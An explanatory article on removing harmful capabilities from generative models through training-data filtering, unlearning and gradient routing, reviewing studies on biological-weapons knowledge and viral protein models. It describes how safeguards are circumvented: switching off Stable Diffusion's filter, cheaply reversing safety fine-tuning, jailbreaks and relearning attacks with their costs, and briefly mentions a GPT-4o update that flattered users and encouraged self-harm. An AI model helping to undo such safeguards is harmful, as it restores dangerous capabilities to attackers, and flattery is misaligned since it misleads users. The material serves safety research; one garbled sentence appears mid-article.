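# Function purification: removing harmful capabilities from generative models during development

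## What does it mean to remove a capability from a generative model?

Capability removal is any change a developer makes to a generative model's training data, training procedure or internal numbers to leave the model unable to do a harmful task. A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, video or biological sequences after training on a large collection of existing ones. Harmful tasks include making sexual images of children and giving technical help with a biological weapon. Most other safeguards against such misuse leave the ability in the model and block requests for it or the resulting outputs.

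"Function purification" is a little-used label for this approach. Researchers publish the work under narrower names: data filtering (leaving harmful material out of the training data), concept erasure (changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen subject or style), unlearning (changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material) and tamper resistance (how well a safeguard keeps working when someone deliberately alters the model). The label can also mislead because "purification" has a settled meaning elsewhere in machine learning. In adversarial purification, the subject of *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), a generative model removes small disturbances that an attacker has added to another model's input, without removing a capability from either model.

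### How developers train and run these models

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The model's behavior is determined by its weights, numbers inside the function that start out random. Large models have billions of them. In training, a computer runs the function on a passage of real text, looks up the probability *p* that the function gave to the token that came next, and computes an error, −log *p*. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, covers trillions of tokens.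 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this stage.

Many image and video generators are diffusion models. To train one, the developer takes a captioned picture, mixes a known amount of random noise into it, and has the network estimate the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at a time, using the user's caption to guide each estimate, until an image remains.

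Each training example changes many of a generative model's weights, and each weight is affected by many examples. Unlike a database, the model therefore has no separate entry for a document or picture that an engineer could find and delete. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) list this first among the reasons why policymakers expect too much of unlearning.

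Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data, usually far less data than pretraining took. Developers fine-tune a raw language model so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous ones. Anyone else who can train the model can also fine-tune it for their own purposes, without changing all the weights. The most popular way to do this is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose one block of the network is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves this grid, $W$, unchanged and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$, which hold 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the original. People can share the result as a small file and load it on top of the model, for instance to add one artist's style to an image generator. The same kind of file can add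 a harmful skill, so a developer who removes a capability has to consider how easily someone could restore it.

### Gating and shaping

A safety case is a structured argument that a system poses less risk than a stated threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant and sorts the safeguards against misuse into two groups, gating and shaping. Gating keeps users away from harmful skills that the model has. It includes training the model to refuse, monitoring requests and outputs with separate classifiers, and restricting access to vetted people. Capability removal belongs to the second group, shaping, in which the model lacks the harmful skills because the developer curated the training data or applied unlearning afterwards.

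Clymer and colleagues' worked argument covers only gating. Suppose that an attacker needs answers to *r* harmful requests and can get *Q* of them answered per day without safeguards. This takes *r/Q* days. With safeguards it takes *r/Q* + *E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the time spent evading them, and the attacker then has the same chance of success that the unprotected assistant would have given at *r/Q*. Gating therefore delays attackers. If the delay is long enough, most people give up, which may be all the protection a developer needs. But when Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards, they assume that the assistant then behaves like the unprotected one. Shaping, where it works, lowers the attacker's chance of success instead of only adding delay.

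Refusal training changes a model's weights, but it still counts as gating rather than shaping. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that the company's own refusals and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs but leave the stored knowledge as it was. Undoing refusal training can be cheap because the model only has to stop refusing and doesn't have to be taught anything dangerous. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers from the GPT-4 period, reports a study that reversed the safety fine-tuning of several Llama models (Meta's downloadable language models) for under $200.

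If removal worked, a developer could also make a simpler safety argument to regulators and the public. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the system cannot do the harm. In a red-teaming case, the developer reports how hard hired attackers found it to break the safeguards. An inability case does not depend on the attackers' skill. Shah and colleagues call removal ideal but do not build their plan on it. They say that it has "so far remained elusive technically" and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. They classify removal as "capability suppression", though in most of the unlearning literature suppression means nearly the opposite, a change that stops a capability from showing while the model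 still contains it. Clymer and colleagues also consider the value of data curation against misuse an open question and current unlearning fragile.

One reason to shape a model, rather than just add a filter around it, is that anyone who has the model can remove the filter. Stability AI released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to the public in August 2022, with a safety filter as a separate program. After the generator finished a picture, the filter compared a numerical summary of it with a fixed list of mostly sexual concepts and blanked the picture if the match was too close. Such a filter can work on a company's website, because the company runs it. But people who downloaded Stable Diffusion ran both programs on their own computers and could switch the filter off in the code. The generator then worked as before, because the filter had never changed its weights. Clifford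 makes the same point about filters, hidden instructions and output ranking in general, which users can often disable by changing a few lines of code, and Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

### What a user can reach

How much a safeguard has to withstand depends on the user's access to the model, and three levels cover most cases.

At the level of prompting, a person types requests into a website or sends them through an API (a connection that lets customers' software use the model), and the model stays on the provider's machines. Users can still try jailbreaks, prompts written to get around the refusals, and Clymer and colleagues describe existing models as highly vulnerable to them. But the provider has many chances to respond. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers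 on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, bans suspicious accounts, and restricts the service within a month if the estimated risk becomes too high. Removal adds another useful layer of protection because a jailbreak cannot draw out knowledge that the model lacks.

Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and hosts the result, so the customer changes the weights without seeing them. The provider can still gate the new copy by inspecting the uploaded data and running its filters around the model, but the customer's data can weaken the refusals trained into the weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the published demonstrations of harmful tampering used such services.

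Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. A thief who steals a closed model's weights can also run and change them, which is why Shah and colleagues treat the security of the weights as part of preventing misuse. People who hold the weights can fine-tune, compress or edit the model without a provider watching, and the developer cannot take it back. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company returned to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models, which has more than 3 million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

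Once a model's weights can be downloaded, outside gating no longer works and refusal training is easy to reverse. Only shaping remains, and it offers no certainty either. Casper and colleagues grant that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". This also matters to people who use only closed models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year, so a capability that providers now guard behind an API may well be available in a downloadable model soon after.

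### Three meanings of "removed"

A developer who announces that a capability is gone may be making any of three claims, and they need very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model no longer shows the capability, meaning that it has stopped answering test questions correctly. For dangerous knowledge, a common yardstick is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber-security risks. Bogen and colleagues describe the usual routine of testing the model before and after applying the method, then taking the drop in score as a proxy for the loss of unsafe knowledge. Suppression passes this test as easily as removal does. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, suppression can act on the input text, the intermediate values inside the network, or the scores for the next token. None of these requires removing knowledge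 from the weights. The survey nonetheless presents suppression as the pragmatic choice, because true removal often means modifying all the weights and complete removal is hard to guarantee.

A stricter claim is that the treated model matches a model that never trained on the material. Researchers call the data whose effect should disappear the forget set, and the data on which performance should stay the same the retain set. The ideal result is then the model that the developer would have got by repeating the whole training without the forget set, and many papers call this retraining the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues keep that phrase in quotation marks, partly because retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, and partly because a capability is not a list of documents or images, as a forget set is. For example, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman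 and still have a model that draws him, using what it learned from pictures of people in Halloween costumes. The developer could instead remove comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, and ruin the model for much else. They also point to CommonCanvas, an image generator that can produce Mickey Mouse even though its only training pictures of him were personal photographs.

This objection seems to me-too for cartoon characters and weapons alike, though the stakes differ.

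The objection applies to weapons as much as to cartoon characters. A model trained without any papers on a given toxin may still work out part of the synthesis from ordinary chemistry, and filtering out ordinary chemistry would make the model less useful to every honest chemist who uses it. A user can also paste a missing paper into the prompt, which earlier work cited by Bogen and colleagues calls "ununlearning".

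The strictest claim is that restoring the capability takes as much data and computing as teaching it to a model that never had it. Testers check this with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the treated model on relevant material, record how its score rises, and do the same with a comparison model that never saw the forget set. Models with quite different weights can give the same answers to a limited list of questions, so matching answers do not show that two models would relearn at the same rate.

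Claims to have removed a capability can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test of a hazardous subject, where guessing gives 25%. One developer applies unlearning to it. Another trains the same kind of model from scratch without the hazardous material. Testers then fine-tune both models on the same examples.

| Invented figures | Score before fine-tuning | Score after 100 examples | Examples needed to reach 65% |
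|---|---|---|---|
| Model after unlearning | 27% | 65% | 100 |
| Model trained without the material | 27% | 29% | 10,000 |

Before fine-tuning, the two models look alike, and anyone who saw only the first column would call both a success. But the model that went through unlearning needs only a hundredth as many examples to relearn the subject. Its knowledge was probably still in the weights, and unlearning had only kept the model from using it in answers. A hundred examples are far too few to teach the subject but enough to restore access to it. Real results often follow this pattern. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

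The relearning test also has weaknesses. The number of examples needed depends on which examples the testers choose and how skilfully they train the model, so a better attempt may restore a capability that an earlier one failed to restore. The test also requires a comparison model, which for the largest models means an expensive second full training run. Finally, the standard is relative to that comparison model. Suppose the model trained without the material needed only 500 examples to reach 65%, because it was already strong in the neighbouring sciences. Unlearning that matched it perfectly would meet the strictest of the three claims, but anyone with the weights and 500 examples could still restore the capability.

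## Can a capability be prevented by leaving data out of training?

Data filtering has an advantage over methods that repair a finished model, because a model that never trained on the harmful material has no suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover. But real filters miss some harmful documents and discard some harmless ones. A model may also infer the missing subject from the rest of its training data, and anyone with the weights can teach it the subject afterwards, though this may take a lot of effort or very little.

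Developers already filter the training data for some of the models they release. Stability AI did so for Stable Diffusion 2.x and OpenAI for gpt-oss, and the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two open-weight models of DNA and proteins, left out large sets of viral sequences. Companies rarely explain how they filter or check the result. More useful evidence comes from three studies that compared versions of the same model trained with and without the harmful material.

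### From a definition to a training set

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a language model that knows nothing about biological weapons. They began by borrowing a definition of the harmful domain from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP's makers had collected 24,453 biology papers on sensitive topics and 66,360 on general biology, and O'Brien and colleagues treated any document that resembled the sensitive papers as harmful. WMDP covers what its makers call proxy knowledge, facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones. A company that filters a commercial model would have to decide for itself what to filter out of subjects useful to both vaccine designers and attackers, and O'Brien and colleagues say they don't address this problem.

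In the next step, keyword screening, a language model extracted technical terms that seldom occur in ordinary text from 15,231 of the sensitive papers. After further checks, including one that discarded terms common in general biology, 6,178 terms remained. A program then searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining collection, stayed in without further inspection. The search takes little compute because it only matches strings of letters, but this also makes it crude. The list includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine" as well as the names of dangerous virus families.

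A classifier can then inspect the documents that the keywords flagged. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that they trained on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text is harmful. Nearly all of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in a lecture transcript or an exam, so they had another language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the training data. The classifier scores a long document piece by piece, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above a chosen threshold.

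Finally, the developer trains a model from scratch on the remaining documents. For a fair comparison, the filtered and unfiltered models must train on equal amounts of text, because otherwise a lower score might only reflect less training. O'Brien and colleagues made up the difference by going through the remaining documents slightly more than once. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation. The training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours for a model that is small by commercial standards, and a developer who later finds a mistake in the filter has to repeat it.

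### Choosing the threshold

A higher classifier threshold means a document must look more suspicious to be removed, so more harmful documents stay in. O'Brien and colleagues report that keywords alone removed 9.36% of the documents in the science-heavy text they used in the last stage of training. Adding the classifier cut this to 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105 and to 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

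Nobody knows how many of those documents were really harmful, so the example below assumes 10,000 harmful documents in a collection of one million. The numbers of documents removed are based on the real percentages. The keyword list catches 98% of the harmful documents, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but the number that the classifier misses is invented.

| Filter | Documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents lost |
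|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone | 93,600 | 200 | 83,800 |
| Keywords, then classifier at 0.0105 | 49,600 | 500 | 40,100 |
| Keywords, then classifier at 0.5 | 20,200 | 2,000 | 12,200 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 removes 1,500 more harmful documents and 27,900 more harmless ones, or about 19 harmless documents for each harmful one. Dropping the classifier removes another 300 harmful documents and 43,700 harmless ones, or about 146 for each. The harmless documents removed are mostly from virology, immunology and vaccine research, because papers in those fields share the vocabulary of the harmful ones.

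These counts don't measure how much a model learns from each document the filter misses. Removing 950 of a thousand papers that repeat the same fact may achieve little, while deleting a single document may remove a rare laboratory protocol. Measuring the effect requires training the models and testing them. When O'Brien and colleagues did so, the stricter and gentler filters reduced hazardous knowledge by about the same amount. On two tests of hazardous biology, the unfiltered model averaged 39.7%, compared with 29.9% for the stricter filter, which used keywords alone throughout training, and 30.5% for the gentler one, which used keywords followed by the classifier. On general tests, the gentler filter did slightly better, at 57.4% against 55.5%.

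Researchers at Anthropic found that a classifier's accuracy on test documents can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmless ones and a version without refusal training to write harmful ones. The most accurate detector on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried using it to check what a much smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differed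 too much from the synthetic test documents. Imperfect labels are one reason other researchers try to confine harmful knowledge to chosen weights instead.

### What filtered language models no longer know

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They had to revise WMDP's biology questions before using them as a test, because the options often reveal the correct answer. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

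The unfiltered model scored 43.0% on the cleaned multiple-choice test and 36.3% on the harder one. With keyword filtering throughout, the scores fell to 35.4% and 24.4%, the second no better than the 25% expected from guessing. On MMLU, a general test of 57 school and university subjects, the filtered model scored 43.2%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model. To check whether the filtered model did worse on hazardous biology only because it was unused to multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 such questions from other fields. Both gained about two points on hazardous biology, so the gap remained.

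The multiple-choice score stayed well above chance, perhaps because the answer options still contained clues or because ordinary biology answers some of the questions. The unfiltered model was also weak at biology. It answered 53% of WMDP's full set of biology questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, answered 72%. A filter that works for a model with this level of knowledge may leave more harmful knowledge in a model trained on far more text.

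Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, describing their size only as "medium", and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. With the small classifier alone and a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Measured the same way, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed 42% of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice test and all of it on the harder test.

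Tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge showed no significant loss at Anthropic's chosen threshold, nor did tests of chemistry and biology, where over-strict filters did the most damage. The result supports selective filtering, but the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that the filter had little to remove. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, and they list that test as future work.

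### Protein models trained without viruses

Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids instead of words. In training, the model learns to predict amino acids that have been hidden in each chain. This skill helps biologists predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and it might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Most of these models are open-weight and small, so they are easy to copy and change.

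For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They used ESM-2, a widely used design, and a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. Filtering was much simpler than for web text because a database records the organism each protein comes from. The narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the collection). A broader one removed all viral proteins (0.88%), and the broadest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble them (4.8% in total).

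The second column of the table gives the rise in the model's error on hidden amino acids in viral proteins, measured as −log *p*, when the training data contain no viral proteins. A rise of 0.173 means the probability of the correct amino acid falls by about 16% on average. The third column gives the change in the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and the ranking found in laboratory experiments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last column gives the computing cost of fine-tuning the most broadly filtered model until its error matches the unfiltered model's, at Maiwald and colleagues' price of $4 per GPU-hour.

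| Weights in the model | Rise in error on viral proteins | Change in mutation correlation | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | $47–79 |

Filtering affected the larger models more because they would otherwise have learned more about viruses. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model's error stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size. A third test measured how well the models predicted which parts of a folded protein touch each other. Filtering lowered the largest model's precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 on others. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of language models with up to 5 billion weights that also found filtering had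 larger effects on larger models.

The extra error varied widely between viruses. At 3 billion weights, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of it. At 650 million weights, the error rose by 0.070 on proteins from viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens, but by only 0.008 on influenza A. Maiwald and colleagues found that the unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so filtering had more skill to prevent there. The study is therefore better evidence that filtering works on what a model would otherwise have learned than that it protects against the pathogens governments worry about most. Its tests also measure prediction, and nobody has yet established how a change in prediction error affects the danger a model poses.

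### How expensive is it to teach the subject afterwards?

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered language models on WMDP's sensitive papers for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the safeguards of this kind that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

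Co-author Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They describe 10,000 steps of further training as not very much in absolute terms and add that someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding deliberately false biology to the last stage of training, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions.

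The protein study was less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, and the models regained nearly all of the lost performance. This cost less than $80, even for a model with 3 billion weights, and slightly increased errors on non-viral proteins. After further training on laboratory data about mutations, the recovered model performed almost exactly like one trained with viral proteins from the start. They conclude that filtering is effective and selective, but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the right data.

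The two papers differ less in their results than in their conclusions. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a full 305-million-token run on O'Brien and colleagues' model takes about 13 exaFLOPs (13 billion billion operations). Recovery of the largest protein model took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the language experiment as a recovery too, one that cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues call their filter resistant because earlier safeguards failed much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues ask whether an attacker could afford to reverse it.

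The two cases still differ, perhaps most importantly in access to data. Viral protein sequences are public, in a standard format and already labelled, and Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding them from their estimate. Hazardous text is harder to assemble. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that truly dangerous material would also take more expertise to collect. Building such a collection costs an attacker far more than the computing does, unless the attacker can copy someone else's. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made set in their own attack.

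Fine-tuning also gave the protein models much more of what they had missed. Their fine-tuning data contained all 434,907 viral sequences that the virus filter had removed. The language models were fine-tuned on only 24,453 papers, after a keyword filter had removed about 34 million documents. Most of those documents were probably irrelevant to the test, but the papers may not have covered every fact it asked about. The tasks also differ. Proteins in one viral family resemble each other, so a few thousand examples may teach a pattern that helps with the whole family, whereas knowing a fact about one experiment helps little with questions about the next. This explanation seems plausible, but no study has tested it with data, model size and computing held equal.

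The labels "resistant" and "not durable" may give the wrong impression of how model size affects recovery. Among the protein models, a larger model took more computing to restore, both because each step required more and because it had more lost performance to recover. Even the largest had fewer than half as many weights as O'Brien and colleagues' language model. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that recovery could become a serious expense for much larger models if the trend continues, but their data stop at 3 billion weights.

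Scale AI, which took part in tests of models such as Evo 2, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the inner layers of biological models that are already public, despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. Fine-tuning a model to do this takes some technical skill, which might stop people who could easily afford the computing. But GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can now help with fine-tuning, and it describes filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them.

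### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of sensitive biology papers. They gave the models each question once alone and once with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because filtering had not removed their ability to read scientific English and pick out a relevant statement.

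Filtering can still be useful against someone with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the paper for the model can also read it without the model. The model can then help only by explaining and combining what the person has found, which could matter a great deal to a beginner but little to a specialist. Their test only required an answer that was in the text, so it did not measure how much such help is worth.

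Models trained with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best overall results. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. It could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only when a vetted researcher is using it. This would keep some legitimate uses of the missing knowledge available.

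### Domains of knowledge and narrow behaviours

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* finds that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge, such as virology, than for narrow behaviours, such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that a model can learn precise facts, such as those about viruses, only from the small share of documents that contain them. A tendency such as rudeness needs no particular facts, so a model can pick it up from a few examples in a prompt or from text that no filter would flag. To test the idea, they examined two models with 1.7 billion weights that another group had trained, one of them on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to get to behave badly with examples in the prompt. O'Brien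 and colleagues warn against assuming that larger models would behave the same way.

Filtering more broadly also helps within a domain, though with diminishing returns. For the protein models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but added only about 60% more error on viral proteins. The narrower filters mostly impaired the models on the virus families they removed. A model filtered only for a short list of feared pathogens should therefore remain capable with most others.

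### Can a model work out what it never saw?

Generative models are useful because they produce things that were not in their training data, but some of those things may be what the filter was meant to prevent. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this objection about score-based models, which are closely related to the diffusion models that generate images, in *Moderating the Generalization of Score-Based Generative Model*. A score-based model learns a score function, which gives the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. In a diffusion model, the noise estimate serves the same purpose.

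Jiang and colleagues removed undesirable data and retrained from scratch, which is supposedly the gold standard, but found that this did not work. They argue that retraining leaves the original score function unaltered, so the model can still generate the unwanted pictures. They propose changing the function directly to steer generation away from those pictures.

The objection is strong for images, because a forbidden picture may consist entirely of permitted shapes, textures and poses. For example, a model can learn to draw Spiderman from photographs of Halloween costumes. But the objection cannot hold for every filter, because a model learns its score function from training data, and removing enough of that data must change the function. Retraining is most likely to fail when the removed pictures were few or closely resembled those that stayed.

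Protein models can generalise from non-viral proteins to viral ones, but this restores only part of the skill. Removing the non-viral relatives of viral proteins raised the largest model's error on viral proteins by another 0.086, about half as much again as removing the viruses alone, which shows that viral proteins have something in common with the rest of biology. Maiwald and colleagues took the largest model trained with the broadest filter and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed clearly ahead.

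O'Brien and colleagues' language models showed the least sign of generalisation. They scored no better than chance on the harder test, although their training data still contained a great deal of ordinary biology. Answering many WMDP questions requires specific facts, such as the mutations observed in a particular experiment, that cannot be inferred from general knowledge. The objection is stronger for skills that a good chemist or biologist could work out, such as planning a synthesis or finding out why an experiment failed. Neither language study tested those skills, and stronger models are likely to be better at them than the small models in these experiments.

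## Can a capability be confined to some weights during training and then deleted?

When a data filter misses a harmful document, the whole network learns from it. Several research groups have therefore tried training on all the data while letting the harmful documents change only a small reserved part of the network. Before release, the developer deletes that part in the hope of removing the harmful knowledge with it. The developer can also keep a copy of the full network for people with a legitimate need for the knowledge.

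### Gradient routing

Most of this work builds on *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). The developer labels the harmful part of the training data and adds spare units to some of the network's layers. (A unit is one of the intermediate values that a layer computes, and it has its own weights.) Each training example produces a gradient, a list of corrections to the weights. For harmful examples, a mask blocks the corrections to weights outside the spare units. After training, the developer deletes, or ablates, the spare units and briefly trains the rest of the network on harmless text to repair the damage.

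In its simplest form, the rule for updating the weights is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $L(x)$ is the error on document $x$, $\nabla_\theta L(x)$ is the gradient, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask $m(x)$ has a 1 for each weight that the document may change and a 0 for the rest. If the mask is all ones, this is ordinary training. Cloud and colleagues use a more general version, in which the mask applies to the error signals that pass backward between layers and its entries can be any number.

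Suppose a toy model has three weights, *g*, *r* and *f*, with *f* reserved. Its output is *g* on an ordinary document and *r* + *f* on a harmful one, and the correct output is always 1. The error is half the squared difference between 1 and the output. With a learning rate of $\eta$ = 0.5, each step moves every unmasked weight in use by half the remaining difference.

| Document | Mask for *g*, *r*, *f* | *g* | *r* | *f* |
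|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, labelled | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, labelled | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Harmful, unlabelled | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Deleting *f* now lowers the output on harmful documents from 1 to 0.125 and leaves the output on ordinary ones at 0.5. Without masks, the first harmful document would have raised both *r* and *f* to 0.5, and deleting *f* would have removed only half of the harmful skill.

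### Where unlabelled harmful text ends up

In the last row of the table, the unlabelled document could have changed *r*, but *r* barely moved. The reserved weight had already learned most of what could be learned from the document, so there was little error left to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering, since a developer with perfect labels could simply filter.

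A language model with 303 million weights showed signs of absorption. During training, researchers confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of its internal state. That dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although none of those words had been routed. In another experiment, they trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering held up best against retraining.

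Absorption can fail in several ways, and the toy model shows some of them. If the unlabelled document arrives before *f* has learned anything, *r* rises to 0.5 and stays there. The same happens if the reserved part is switched off while the model trains on the document, because all the learning then happens in the other weights. This probably explains why DEMix, an older method, failed in the forest experiment. DEMix gives each kind of text its own block of the network and runs only one block at a time, so the unlabelled forest stories trained the block that the developer keeps.

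Absorption also seems less likely when the missed documents differ in kind from the labelled ones. A reserved part trained on virology papers may help little in predicting a forum post about laboratory equipment, in which case the ordinary weights would learn from the post instead. Most experiments avoid this problem by removing labels at random, but real classifiers tend to miss documents that look unusual.

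### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter variant called selective gradient masking, which applies masks to the weights in every layer. Text confidently labeled harmful runs through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights. Text confidently labeled harmless runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Uncertain text trains the whole network as usual. The reserved weights would absorb nothing from a harmful document confidently labeled harmless, so a developer should keep that category small and clean. In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues put only 10% of the non-biology text in it.

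To measure the effect of missing labels, they trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and then tried to delete the Spanish. They reserved 64 of the 2,048 units in each layer for Spanish, along with one of the 32 attention heads (the components that carry information between words). In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the remaining weights. A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The method also weakened the model's English, about as much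 as stopping a filtered model's training 80% of the way through.

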